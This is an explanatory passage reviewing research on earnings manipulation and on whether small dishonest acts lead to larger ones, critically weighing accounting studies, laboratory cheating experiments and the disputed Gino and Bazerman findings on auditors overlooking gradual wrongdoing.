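Not every overvalued company follows this path. Duong and Pescetto (2019), in *Overvaluation and earnings management*, separated substantially overvalued companies from those that were only relatively overvalued. In the first group, managers inflated earnings with both accruals and real decisions. In the second, managers did not use accruals to manage earnings, and their companies tended to report higher discretionary spending rather than cutting budgets such as advertising. Badertscher's progression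 may therefore require a share price that is very hard to justify.

Gerakos and colleagues looked for both methods in annual accounts. They took 3,268 cases in which a company's profit had risen slightly without any growth in sales, which makes earnings management a reasonable suspicion. They compared these with 19,597 cases in which profit had risen slightly and sales had grown. At the suspect companies, each extra dollar of profit went with a change in the next year's profit about 14 cents worse than at the others. About 6 cents of this came through accruals and 8 cents through cash, which suggests that managers had used both methods. But profit that rises without sales growth may be less likely to last even if nobody has managed it.

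Blocking one method of managing earnings can push managers towards another. *Information versus Investment* (Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina, 2022) models managers' choice between misreporting and distorting the company's real investment. A researcher who tracks only accruals might see them level off and conclude that managers had stopped managing earnings, when they had switched to cutting research.

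### Companies that kept beating forecasts

The worked example assumes managers who will not miss a forecast. Chu and colleagues found that companies that later manipulated their accounts had met or beaten forecasts in 86 percent of quarters in the three years before the manipulation. The figure was 75 percent for American companies in general, and 78 percent for a group matched on size, debt, valuation and growth in profitability.

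The median margin by which companies beat forecasts also shrank, from 21 cents a share three years before the manipulation to 7 cents in the year before it began, 2 cents in its first year, and 1 cent over the whole period of manipulation. After the manipulation stopped, companies met or beat forecasts in only 57 percent of quarters. Their accruals were already higher than normal before the manipulation and peaked during it. This is what one would expect if managers used up the discretion the rules allowed and then broke the rules by just enough to reach the target.

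The targets were also demanding. At the start of each year of manipulation, analysts expected the companies' earnings to grow by an average of 19.6 percent a year over the long term, compared with 16.8 percent for other companies. The manipulating companies' shares traded at 40 times the next year's forecast earnings, compared with 31 times for other companies.

Chu and colleagues found that a record of beating forecasts still predicted manipulation after they controlled for these market pressures and for the chief executive's pay and power. They estimated that a company that had beaten forecasts in 86 percent of quarters had roughly 40 percent higher odds of manipulation than one that had done so in 75 percent. They measured chief executives' overconfidence by unexercised stock options, as Schrand and Zechman had, and found that it no longer predicted manipulation when they compared similar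 companies. This favours pressure over overconfidence as the explanation, although options are an imperfect measure of overconfidence.

The SEC doesn't seem to have created this pattern by investigating companies with suspiciously long runs of success. Chu and colleagues searched the news for what had prompted each investigation and found none that began for that reason. Corrected accounts had prompted 58 percent of the investigations and shareholder lawsuits another 13 percent.

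A larger problem is that 38 of the 136 companies began manipulating their accounts around the time analysts started covering them. These companies had no long public record to protect, so something else must have led them to start. The shrinking margins are also ambiguous, because they could have come from reversals reducing profits or just from the normal slowdown of fast-growing companies.

### Gallon pushing at Coca-Cola

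The SEC's 2005 order on Coca-Cola, which Chu and colleagues quote, describes a company under this kind of pressure. From 1990 to 1996, Coca-Cola consistently met or exceeded expectations while its earnings per share grew by 18.3 percent a year, more than twice the average for large American companies. By the end of 1996, its shares cost 38.1 times its annual earnings, compared with an average of 20.8. Competition was increasing and some of its markets were weakening, but the company still publicly forecast growth of 15 to 20 percent a year.

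From 1997 to 1999, Coca-Cola asked its bottlers in Japan to buy extra concentrate at or near the end of each reporting period, a practice known as "gallon pushing". Without the income from these sales, it would have missed analysts' forecasts in eight of the 12 quarters. Coca-Cola met or beat the forecast in all 12, while Heinz, which Chu and colleagues matched it with, missed two.

Much of this fits the Coca-Cola example. The target kept rising while business slowed, and a company with such an expensive share price had a lot to lose by admitting the slowdown. There was probably a form of reversal too, since bottlers who had bought more concentrate than they needed in March would have needed less in the spring, leaving Coca-Cola with a larger gap to fill by the end of June. That might be why the company pushed extra concentrate on bottlers even in periods when it could have met the forecast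 without it.

Other parts of the Coca-Cola case don't fit. The company deliberately moved sales forward from the start, so nobody needed to make an optimistic estimate. The bottlers did buy the concentrate, which makes the practice closer to real earnings management than to a false reserve. The surplus sat in the bottlers' warehouses, where Barton and Simko's measure would miss it unless Coca-Cola had sold it on credit. We know from the eight quarters how often the extra sales mattered, but not whether they grew.

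### Growth as a choice

The managers in the worked example consider only the forecast. Economists have built models in which managers also consider the risk of getting caught and choose how much to overstate each year.

Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, fitted such a model to data on American companies from 2003 to 2010. (GAAP is the set of American accounting rules.) In the model, old misstatements unwind each year and the chief executive chooses new ones, as in the worked example. The penalty limits these misstatements, and it depends on how wrong the company's books are when somebody finds out.

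She estimated that a chief executive who misstated revenue faced a 2.95 percent chance of detection each year, or 13.9 percent over five years. Only about 15 percent of those caught would lose their jobs, so the chance of being caught and dismissed within five years was about one in 50. At that level of risk, her model implies that 60 percent of chief executives misstate earnings at least once. If she is right, most deliberate misstatements either stay manageable or are never discovered.

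*Consequences of Misreporting* (Celentano, Choi and Coyle, 2026) uses 40,311 annual observations of American companies from 2003 to 2019. In its model, managers inflate profits so that the company can raise money more cheaply. Reported profit equals true profit plus this year's accumulated overstatement minus last year's. In the fourth year of the worked example, that is 100 + 50 − 30 = 120. A company that keeps its accumulated overstatement constant gets no boost to its reported profit, but it can still be caught. To get out, it has to reduce the overstatement to zero, reporting less than its true profit while it does so.

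Companies in this model build up an overstatement quickly at first and then more slowly, until the benefit of adding to it no longer justifies the risk. Among the companies that were caught, misreporting had lasted an average of 4.6 years and the accumulated overstatement had reached 5.7 percent of assets. That is a little over 1 percent of assets a year, which looks more like steady accumulation than explosive growth.

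The levelling off is weaker evidence than it seems, because Celentano and colleagues built it into their model. They assumed that the costs of changing an overstatement, and the fines for having one, rise with the square of its size. They also let managers inflate profits by a bit less when inflating them gets too expensive, a freedom that managers who feel they must hit a particular forecast don't have.

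Overstatements may also grow, independently of reversals, because managers learn from not getting caught. Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2024) propose this in *Fraud Power Laws* to explain why a few cases get so large. They examined 1,173 corrections of probably deliberate misstatements between 2005 and 2021, and the largest fifth accounted for 92 percent of the total amount, measured relative to company size.

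A manager might think there is an even chance that the company's auditor is competent. A competent auditor would have a 30 percent chance of catching a fraud each year, and an incompetent one would have no chance. If the manager commits a small fraud and goes undetected for four years, the manager should then put the chance that the auditor is competent at only 19 percent. The risk of getting caught in the next year has fallen from 15 percent to about 6 percent, so a larger fraud now looks worthwhile.

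Cheynel and colleagues conclude that more intensive detection can increase fraud, because managers identify an ineffective monitor sooner. Suppose a competent auditor caught 60 percent of frauds each year. The manager would then be even more confident that the auditor was ineffective after only two years without being caught, and would put the chance of a competent auditor at 14 percent.

They report that their data support the learning explanation, but learning and reversals could easily occur in the same company. The two should lead to different behaviour when business improves. Managers struggling with reversals would use a good year to reduce the overstatement, as in the bottom row of the recovery table, while managers who have learned that nobody is checking would have no reason to stop overstating.

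## Whether small transgressions lead a person to larger ones

The psychological version of the slippery slope holds that doing wrong once makes it easier for a person to do wrong again. On this account, someone who slightly understates a bad-debt reserve one year is more willing to invent a sale the next, even if the risk of being caught is the same and there is no reversal of the earlier adjustment to hide. This differs from the case of managers who keep overstating profit because no auditor has caught them, since those managers have changed their view of the risk.

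Psychologists have two main explanations for how small transgressions can lead to larger ones. The first is Albert Bandura's idea of moral disengagement. People tempted to break their own standards can tell themselves that someone else is responsible, that others do much worse, or that they have a good reason. A small act is easier to excuse than a large one, and the same excuse often covers a slightly larger act. Reeck and Ariely explain in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (2025) that Bandura thought people also reproach themselves less each time, until they routinely do what they once found unacceptable.

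The second explanation is emotional habituation, in which a feeling fades as its cause is repeated. A person who feels uneasy about a first lie will feel less uneasy about a tenth lie of the same size, and could then tell a larger one without feeling worse than they did the first time.

If people slide because they make excuses, small steps should lead them further than a sudden large act, which is hard to excuse. Anything that draws their attention to their own conduct should also slow them down. If the cause is habituation, repetition alone is enough, so people should lie more over time even when the temptation stays the same. A long break should also bring back some of the unease, which could matter for managers who publish accounts only every three months.

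### Small rewards before large ones

The best-known evidence that small transgressions lead to larger ones comes from *The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015), which reports four experiments with several rounds each. In one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 college students solved maths problems, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. Without their knowledge, a code linked their discarded worksheets to their answer sheets, so the researchers could later see who had taken too much.

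The students worked under one of three pay schedules. The table gives the pay for each correct answer.

| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | $0.25 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Abrupt | Nothing | Nothing | $2.50 |
| Consistent | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

Students in the gradual condition cheated at double the rate of the others. Students in the consistent condition also had two rounds to discover that nobody seemed to be checking, and they had more to gain from discovering it. If the gradual group cheated more only because they had learned that cheating was safe, the consistent group should have cheated at least as much.

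However, the experiment had only about 24 students in each condition, and it increased the reward for lying rather than the size of the lie. A student who claims to have solved one more problem than they did tells the same lie for 25 cents as for $2.50. The experiment also compared pay schedules, not students who had cheated early with students who had not. The result is evidence that small temptations lead to more cheating later. To conclude that small transgressions do so, we have to assume that the students who gave in early were the ones who cheated more at the end.

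Two of the other experiments used a quicker task. Dots flash on either side of a line, and participants report which side had more. They earn more for naming one side than the other. Reeck and Ariely describe a version with 92 participants and 50 rounds. In the gradual condition, chances to profit from a wrong answer became increasingly frequent. In the abrupt condition, they appeared only in the last five rounds.

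Reeck and Ariely re-analysed the data to see who had given the better-paying answer in all of the last five rounds. In the gradual condition, 26.1 percent of participants had done so, compared with 6.5 percent in the abrupt condition. If the groups were equal in size, that would be 12 people and 3. Reeck and Ariely found the same pattern in another experiment with 207 participants.

Welsh and colleagues also tried to measure the excuses. Just before the final rounds, they asked participants how far they agreed with four statements, such as that occasionally choosing the wrong side is no big deal when people misrepresent themselves so grossly elsewhere. Participants in the gradual condition agreed more, and those who agreed more cheated more. The researchers concluded that gradual change led to cheating through moral disengagement, a relationship statisticians call mediation.

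The order of events makes this less convincing. By Reeck and Ariely's count, everyone who cheated throughout the last five rounds had begun an unbroken run of better-paying answers by round 42, before the questions about excuses. Some answers in those runs must have been honest, but participants in the gradual condition had already had chances to cheat, so they may have been excusing what they had done rather than preparing to cheat later. Reeck and Ariely's estimate of the link, 0.47, is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 1.22, which barely excludes zero.

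Welsh and colleagues also found a way to reduce the effect. They had some participants complete words such as "vigilance", write down an outcome they strongly wanted to avoid, and describe how they would avoid it. These participants cheated less in the final period. The slide is therefore not inevitable, at least over half an hour in a laboratory. However, thinking about bad outcomes may have made people more afraid of getting caught without weakening their excuses for cheating.

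### Repeating the same lie

Neil Garrett and colleagues tested in 2016 whether people's lies grow even when the temptation to lie stays the same. Participants looked at photographs of glass jars full of pennies and advised a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, on how much money each jar held. The participants had a larger and clearer picture than the partner, and knew that every jar held between £15 and £35.

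The partner supposedly believed that an accurate guess would pay both of them, but the participants knew that the rules changed between blocks of 60 trials. In one block, participants earned more when the partner guessed too high, at the partner's expense. In another, both gained from a high guess, and in a third, only the partner gained, at the participant's expense. The researchers used a block in which accuracy paid both to learn how much each participant really thought was in each jar, so they could measure lies in pounds without asking participants whether they had lied.

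The 55 participants exaggerated by an average of about £7 when the partner lost out and about £13 when both gained. In both cases, their lies grew over the 60 trials. When lying would have cost them money, they told the truth on average, and this did not change over the trials.

In a second experiment, with 25 people, participants told bigger and bigger lies when only they benefited. When only the partner benefited and the participant's own pay was fixed, the lies started out about as large but did not grow significantly. Tiredness or boredom would have affected both conditions, so neither explains the difference. The habituation account is also limited, because repetition alone was not enough to make the lies grow. Perhaps people feel little unease to begin with when they lie for someone else's benefit, so they have little to get used to.

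The growth was modest. Engelmann and Fehr (2016) call it "small but gradual" in *The slippery slope of dishonesty*, a commentary published with the study. Garrett's team reported correlations of 0.66 and 0.83 between the trial number and the average lie. Averaging 55 people's answers on every trial raises these correlations because it removes most of the ups and downs in each person's behaviour. Within individuals, the average correlation was below 0.3, so a single participant's lies would typically have gone up and down, with a slight upward drift.

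Twenty-five of the 55 participants did the task in a brain scanner. The researchers looked mainly at the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and found that it responded less to a lie of a given size as the block went on. When the response per pound of lying dropped on one trial, the next lie tended to grow. This fits habituation well, but the link is harder to interpret because the size of the current lie is used to calculate both the drop in response and the growth of the next lie. The amygdala also responds to many things besides guilt. Engelmann and Fehr wanted researchers to measure bodily arousal and ask people about their feelings before concluding that fading emotion was responsible.

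Whatever faded did not seem to fade permanently. Reeck and Ariely found that in the last tenth of each block, 52 percent of the 25 people in the scanner lied on every trial when the partner lost out, 72 percent did when both gained, and only 8 percent did when lying cost them money. The same people took part in all these blocks, in varying order, so many who had lied constantly under one set of rules stopped doing so under another. Giving up a lie that loses money is weak evidence of honesty, but the change does suggest that participants were responding to the situation and had not become generally dishonest.

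### Cheating without a pause

Reeck and Ariely also ran their own experiments to see whether some people eventually stop deciding each time and always choose the answer that pays more. In the first, 36 students did 100 paid trials of the dots task, earning 5 cents for answering "right" and half a cent for answering "left". By the end, 53 percent of them were giving the better-paying answer on every trial. They started doing this at trial 41 on average, but one started at trial 3 and another at trial 89.

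In a second experiment, 19 percent of 78 students ended up the same way, but at least one had started cheating on the first trial and so did not progress to it gradually. The measure classifies people by how they finished, so it combines those who gave way slowly with those who never intended to answer honestly.

In the first experiment, the students also answered faster once they were cheating all the time, taking about 0.4 seconds instead of 0.7. Reeck and Ariely take this as a sign that the students had stopped deliberating. But people doing the same task 100 times would probably speed up anyway.

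Their third experiment gives better support to moral disengagement. Half the participants saw a running total of their earnings, and 45 percent of them ended up cheating continuously. The other half saw a running count of their "left" and "right" answers, and only 10 percent of them did. People who see a lopsided count of their own answers find it harder to ignore what they are doing. The count may also have reminded participants that the researchers could see it.

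Participants who cheated continuously rated their own behaviour as less ethical than other participants rated theirs, and they judged continuous cheating in general about as harshly as the others did. Any excuses they made had therefore not convinced them that they had done nothing wrong.

Pressure also appears to matter. Reeck and Ariely re-analysed an experiment in which Eesha Sharma and colleagues had people play a rigged slot machine before each of four rounds of the dots task. Among those who lost $2.50 every time, the share who cheated continuously rose from 38 percent in the first round to 66 percent in the last. Among those who won $2.50 every time, it rose from 19 to 26 percent. The losers resemble executives whose business keeps getting worse, a group that Schrand and Zechman saw misstate more each year. But the losers also had more to make up in each round, so they may have cheated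 more because of their growing losses rather than because they had cheated before.

Reeck and Ariely's work is not an independent check on Garrett's, because Dan Ariely also helped design and co-wrote Garrett's study. Another reason for caution is that in 2021 a journal retracted a 2012 paper on honesty that Ariely had co-written, after other researchers found fabricated data in one of its experiments. Ariely denied fabricating the data. That paper was separate from the jar experiments, for which Garrett collected the data.

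### Financial executives

Most participants in these experiments were students playing for small sums. For *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, Anna Rose, Jacob Rose and colleagues (2020) gave a fictional case to practising Dutch financial controllers and to executives studying for an MBA. Some participants first decided whether to break a minor rule about marketing items, where breaking it did no harm to investors. Participants then decided whether to misreport earnings in a case involving a warranty estimate.

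The researchers also varied the "tone at the top", meaning the chief financial officer's attitude. In the positive version, the officer was kind to employees and not aggressive about earnings. Participants were willing to misreport for this officer whether or not the case included the minor violation. When the officer set a negative tone, the minor violation did not make it easier to move on to misreporting.

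This result counts against the slippery slope, because if executives will misreport for a boss they like without first taking a smaller step, the smaller step isn't necessary. The result is consistent with the convicted executives' recollections, in which going along with colleagues and superiors played a large part. It would also surprise many auditors, who treated the negative tone as the warning sign in the researchers' second study.

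Rose and colleagues also raise the possibility, in a footnote, that participants who chose to break the minor rule already thought rules unimportant. In that case, a stable disposition rather than the minor violation would explain the misreporting. The executives were also deciding for an imaginary company, with no bonus or job at stake, so their answers reflect what they thought they or others would do.

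### A banquet or a holiday

*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reported nearly the opposite of what Welsh and colleagues found. In the first of its four experiments, 86 students each played the head of a construction company, bidding against a rival for a contract worth $120,000. There were five rounds, and each company could bid up to $50,000. The higher bidder won the contract, and equal bidders split it. Since both companies could afford the maximum bid, players had a lot to gain from breaking ties in their own favor.

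Players could win ties by bribing the official who awarded the contract. In the abrupt condition, they could invite the official on a private holiday and win every tie. In the gradual condition, they could first invite the official to a banquet, which won them only some of the ties, and then add the holiday to win the rest. The full bribe cost the same in both conditions.

Published accounts differ on what players gained from the banquet. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* reports that it gave them an advantage in a quarter of the later rounds. Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, which two of the researchers helped write, reports that it won them half of the later ties.

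Players were much more likely to offer the holiday in the abrupt condition, where they could do so at once. Jacobs reports in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* that the odds were 4.82 times as high as in the gradual condition. Odds are the number of players who offered the holiday divided by the number who didn't, so the share of players who offered it was less than 4.82 times as large. For example, if 20 percent had offered it in the gradual condition, about 55 percent would have done so in the abrupt condition.

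Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger online version, in a version with real money, and in one where people took all the roles that a computer had played before. Players consistently rated the severe bribe as less moral than the mild one, so those who jumped straight to it knew it was worse. The researchers made their data and materials public, but all four experiments came from one team using one game.

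The researchers suggest that people find a single serious act easier to live with than two acts, because each new bribe threatens their view of themselves as decent. A person can call one bribe, such as a holiday, an exception. Alternatively, players may have felt that they deserved a rare opportunity. The Scientific American article leaves the reason open, and the four experiments did not settle it. The experiments did show that neither the size of the payoffs nor the players' moral judgements accounted for the difference.

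### When lying levels off or falls

Other researchers have given people many chances to lie and not found that they lied more over time. Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, had participants roll a die under a cup and report the number, with more money for higher numbers. Honest reports would average 3.5. In the first experiment, 40 people made 90 reports each, and their average fell from 3.82 in the first half to 3.70 in the second. The decrease was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), but a slippery slope would have produced an increase.

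In their second experiment, 46 people did the task online. For half of the task, participants' bonuses depended on all their reports, and for the other half, on one report chosen at random, as in Garrett's study. Lying did not change significantly over time under either rule. This result counts against Garrett's finding, but the experiment did not exactly repeat Garrett's study. Participants had no partner to mislead, and they memorised strings of letters between rolls, which made them more honest.

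In 2015, Daniel Effron and colleagues reported a different pattern. When people knew how many chances to cheat they would have, they cheated more at the last one instead of steadily more over time, apparently because they did not want to regret missing it. An experimenter who compared only the first and last rounds could mistake this for a gradual increase.

Effron's participants earned the total from all their rounds, while Garrett's expected to receive the pay for one random round. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this difference in pay explained the conflicting results. In the study, 76 students each reported 20 die rolls. Lying increased over the rounds among students paid for one random round, but rose and then fell among those paid for every round.

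The fall in the second curve may be partly an artefact. Wu and colleagues made their curves start from zero at an imaginary round before the first. With that constraint, the type of curve they used for these students rises until about round 12 and then falls, even if the same share of people lie in every round. A separate test did find that lying changed differently under the two pay rules, so that difference is probably real.

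In their next two experiments, they avoided this problem by also fitting straight lines that did not have to start at zero. All participants received the total from 20 rounds. Some also got a reasonable basic fee, which left them more satisfied with their pay, while others got a small fee or none. The table gives the share of participants lying in the first and last rounds, calculated from those lines.

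| Experiment and group | Round 1 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, less satisfied | 11% | 22% |
| Second experiment, more satisfied | 9% | 6% |
| Third experiment, less satisfied | 13% | 28% |
| Third experiment, more satisfied | 8% | 2% |

Lying roughly doubled among the less satisfied and fell among the more satisfied. In the second experiment, the fall could be due to chance, and one of the researchers' tests found no significant difference in how the two groups changed from round to round. The third experiment, with 128 students, gave clearer results.

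If this applies outside the laboratory, it suggests another interpretation of the low bonuses of the executives in Schrand and Zechman's misreporting cases. Schrand and Zechman took those bonuses as a sign of overconfidence, but people who feel underpaid may be readier to lie. However, executives are very different from students earning a few yuan, and the executives' employers presumably benefited more from false profits than from honest ones.

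Wu and colleagues explain the decline with the psychologist Mordecai Nisan's moral balance theory, in which people allow themselves some wrongdoing but try to stay near a level they can accept. Someone who has lied a few times will therefore compensate by behaving better for a while. This is the reverse of a slippery slope, because the earlier lapses make the next one less likely.

The falling rates fit this theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people stop lying when they have enough money. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to follow individuals and see whether those who had just lied became more honest than those who had not. Wu and colleagues report how many people lied in each round, which doesn't show how individuals changed.

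One of Reeck and Ariely's experiments gives a hint that individuals don't try to make up for their lapses. After a round in which the better-paying answer was often false, participants could choose a new scheme that paid 2.5 cents for every answer, which removed the temptation to cheat. Of those who had been fairly honest, 68 percent chose it, compared with only 33 percent of those who had cheated continuously. If the cheaters had been trying to make up for their lapses, they would have chosen it more often than the honest participants. But the comparison is uneven, because the new scheme cost an honest person 70 cents and a committed cheater $2.50. The five cheaters who did choose it gave mostly accurate answers afterwards.

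### Why the results differ

Researchers have directly tested only one of the likely explanations, the payment rule, and have got different results. Wu and colleagues found that paying for one random round encouraged a slide from small transgressions to larger ones, while Reis and colleagues compared the same two rules and found no significant difference. The evidence for an effect of a basic fee is stronger, but so far it comes only from Wu's team.

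The studies also differ in what happens to people who refuse the small act. In Welsh's experiments, a student who was honest in the first round still faced the larger temptation in the third. Published descriptions of Köbis's game suggest that players had to offer the banquet before they could offer the holiday. That requirement alone could produce much of the result.

Suppose that players have a 60 percent chance of bribing at each opportunity, regardless of what they did before. In the abrupt condition, 60 of every 100 players offer the holiday. In the gradual condition, 60 offer the banquet, and 60 percent of those, or 36 players, go on to offer the holiday. If offering the banquet weakens people's scruples, so that 80 percent of them go on, the number rises to 48, which is still below 60. The gradual condition could exceed 60 only if the banquet also drew in people who would have refused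 the holiday. So Köbis and colleagues may be right that severe bribery is more common when it is available at once, even if offering a small bribe makes a person more willing to offer a large one.

None of these experiments varied whether people could skip the small step, so this explanation remains untested. Welsh's arrangement seems the closer match for accounting, because a manager who sets an honest reserve this year will still have a chance to invent sales three years later.

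The size of the steps may also matter, as may who chooses that size. Garrett's participants decided how much to exaggerate and could add a pound whenever they felt comfortable. Köbis's players had two fixed options, and the step from a banquet to a private holiday may have been too large to feel gradual. Welsh and colleagues used three levels of pay in one experiment and a much finer progression in another, and found a slide in both. None of these studies compared steps that people chose with steps imposed on them.

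The effect of the time between acts is also untested. In Garrett's study, a block of 60 lies took less than 20 minutes. The two psychological explanations predict opposite effects for longer gaps. Köbis thinks people may be especially reluctant to offend twice in rapid succession. If he is right, a year between two sets of accounts should make a second misstatement easier. If habituation is the cause, the unease would have time to return over a year, which should make a second misstatement harder. Reeck and Ariely also suspect that longer gaps would weaken the slide, because people would see each act as a separate event.

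The experiments also leave out the reversals that drive the slippery slope in accounting. No student had to lie in the second round to cover a lie from the first, but a manager may hate the second misstatement more than the first and still make it to hide a reversal.

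## Whether observers overlook gradual wrongdoing

False accounts have to get past a company's auditors, who examine the accounts every year, and its directors, who approve them. Some psychologists think an auditor who would object if managers suddenly inflated profit by $50 million might accept the same overstatement if it built up over several years.

Whether observers overlook gradual wrongdoing doesn't depend on what happens to the wrongdoer's conscience. A manager who planned a large fraud from the start might introduce it in small steps to get it past the auditor. Another manager might slide from small misstatements towards larger ones and be caught by an alert auditor in the second year.

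### Approving a guess

Gino and Bazerman (2009) described the four experiments in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* as the first on this question. In the first experiment, 76 people, mostly students, looked at photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies. In each of 16 rounds, they approved or rejected an estimate of the amount, shown under the photograph. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount. They did not learn whether they had been right until the experiment ended.

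The researchers supplied the estimates. In the gradual condition, they started at $10 and rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in round 11. In the abrupt condition, they stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. Both groups saw the same estimates in the last six rounds.

Participants earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved and nothing for a rejection, so approving a $14 estimate earned them 56 cents. The computer checked the estimate in one round out of ten, on average, and anyone who had approved one outside the 10 percent limit lost $5. For a participant who knew the estimate was false, the expected penalty was therefore 50 cents, which left an average profit of at most 6 cents. Gino and Bazerman meant these incentives to resemble those of an auditor, who has a financial reason to please the client but faces a heavy penalty if caught letting serious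 cheating through.

Over the last six rounds, participants in the gradual condition approved 52 percent of the estimates, compared with 24 percent in the abrupt condition. The table shows this result alongside those of the later experiments. The figures for the second experiment cover only rounds 11 and 12.

| Experiment | Participants | How approvers earned money | Approval, gradual | Approval, abrupt |
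|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of approved estimates, with a possible penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Same as experiment 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3, first half | 73 | Same as experiment 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3, second half | 75 | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct decision | 19% | 3% |

The second experiment tested whether participants believed the estimates they had signed. After round 12, they made their own estimates and earned 8 percent of any that were within 10 percent of the true amount. Their estimates averaged $11.14 in the gradual condition and $10.23 in the abrupt one. The rising estimates had apparently affected how much money participants thought was in the jar, but not by enough to justify most of the approvals. A $14 estimate is within 10 percent of the true amount only if the jar holds at least $12.73. Some participants must have signed an estimate they doubted,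 unless they had changed their minds within a round or two.

In the third experiment, about half of the participants received a fixed fee whatever they approved. They approved fewer estimates than the others, but those in the gradual condition still approved about twice as many as those in the abrupt one, so greed couldn't explain the whole difference.

Gino and Bazerman also looked for signs that people were overlooking the problem without realising it. Participants in the gradual condition made their decisions in 5.6 seconds, compared with 7.4 in the abrupt condition. Both groups then filled in 12 incomplete words, some of which could become either a word about dishonesty, such as "fraud", or a harmless one, such as "fruit". The gradual group produced an average of 0.96 words about dishonesty, and the abrupt group 1.34. The researchers concluded that the gradual change had kept ethics out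 of people's minds. But a sudden jump of $4 would make almost anyone stop and wonder whether something was wrong, so the difference may show only that the abrupt group was surprised.

In the fourth experiment, participants earned $1 for each correct decision, and those in the gradual condition approved only 19 percent of the inflated estimates. The comparison with the first experiment is rough because the participants were different, but it suggests that an auditor's pay matters at least as much as how quickly a client's conduct gets worse.

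### Whether anyone overlooked wrongdoing

One pattern in the approval rates counts against the idea that people failed to notice the change. In the first experiment, 26 percent of the gradual group approved the estimate in round 11, when it was about 40 cents higher than in round 10, and 61 percent approved in round 12, when it had stopped rising. If people had failed to notice the gradual rise, they should have been about as willing to approve in round 11 as in round 12. Approval rose in the same way in the second and third experiments.

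Gino and Bazerman suggested that people may become less sensitive to violations they see repeatedly. But the gradual group had already seen seven estimates outside the 10 percent limit by round 11, so repetition alone doesn't explain why approval more than doubled in the next round. Perhaps participants compared each estimate with the last one and objected to any increase. The published tables begin at round 11, so readers can't check how many people approved the estimates while they were rising.

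It's also unclear whether participants thought they were judging anyone's honesty. Gino and Bazerman asked 36 other people to rate some of the estimates, and they considered the inaccurate ones less ethical. But the researchers had told these raters that the estimates came from people who were paid for accuracy and so had no reason to exaggerate, which suggests that the raters marked down bad guesses in general. Participants in the main experiments may likewise have treated the estimates as information about a jar whose contents were hard to estimate, and adjusted their own opinion after seeing several high figures in a row. An auditor can make that mistake too, but it differs from tolerating misconduct.

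### The failed replication

On 25 February 2025, Bazerman withdrew his support for the paper, stating that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative experiment from it, which had not confirmed the original result. He did not say in the statement which experiment the team had repeated, how many people took part, or how large a difference they found.

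Bodenschatz and Walkowitz used the same kind of audit task with 681 people, about nine times as many as in Gino and Bazerman's first experiment, and found no general effect of gradual change. Gradual change may still affect some people, or have an effect in some circumstances. But a gap near the original 28 percentage points should have been easy to detect with that many participants.

A second paper by the same researchers has had similar problems. In 2010, Gino, Lisa Shu and Bazerman reported that observers judge a decision as less ethical when it happens to turn out badly, especially if they can identify the victim. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025), a team that included Bazerman, repeated one of those experiments in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*. Their preregistered main analysis did not reproduce the result. The experiment tested a different idea, so the failed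 replication isn't direct evidence about gradual change.

A small experiment can produce a striking result by chance, which is often the innocent explanation for a failed replication. Chance is less convincing here because Gino and Bazerman reported clear differences in all four experiments. The later researchers may have changed something that mattered, the original researchers may have published only the experiments that worked, or the original data or analysis may have been faulty. Nobody has publicly established which of these happened.

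### What is known about the original data

Bazerman has reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments. He never had access to the raw data, and he doesn't have the data needed to reproduce the published results.

For the second experiment, the paper reports a test statistic of 24.10 based on 200 decisions, but 74 people making two decisions each would have made 148. Treating the two approval rates, 43 and 12 percent, as counts out of 100 gives exactly the published value. With 148 decisions, the statistic would be about 18, which still indicates a large difference. The error looks like a careless slip and doesn't affect the conclusion.

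Allegations about Gino's other work have increased suspicion of the paper's data. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson write Data Colada, a blog about the reliability of social science. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), they began setting out what they considered evidence of fraud in four papers Gino had co-written. One was the retracted 2012 paper on honesty, which Bazerman and Dan Ariely also co-wrote. They said they believed many more of Gino's papers contained fake data, but didn't list them. Fortune (2023) reported that the journal *Psychological Science* had withdrawn two of the four papers at Harvard's request.

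The four papers date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, so they do not include the 2009 paper. Its journal does not appear to have retracted it.

Gino denies the allegations. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and in November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight claims in her lawsuit against the university. The judge emphasised that he had not decided whether she committed research misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Later that month, she asked him to reconsider her breach of contract claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). Harvard's defamation claim against her is still pending.

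There is no public finding of misconduct in the 2009 paper, but one of its two authors has disowned it and doesn't have the data to check it. Its results are not reliable evidence that people overlook gradual wrongdoing.

### Last year's accounts as a benchmark

The idea remains plausible because people often judge a new case by comparing it with the last one. If last year's accounts were acceptable and this year's are only slightly different, this year's seem acceptable too. Gino and Bazerman took this explanation from Tenbrunsel and Messick, who called it the induction mechanism, and also drew on vision research in which people often miss gradual changes to a picture they are looking at.

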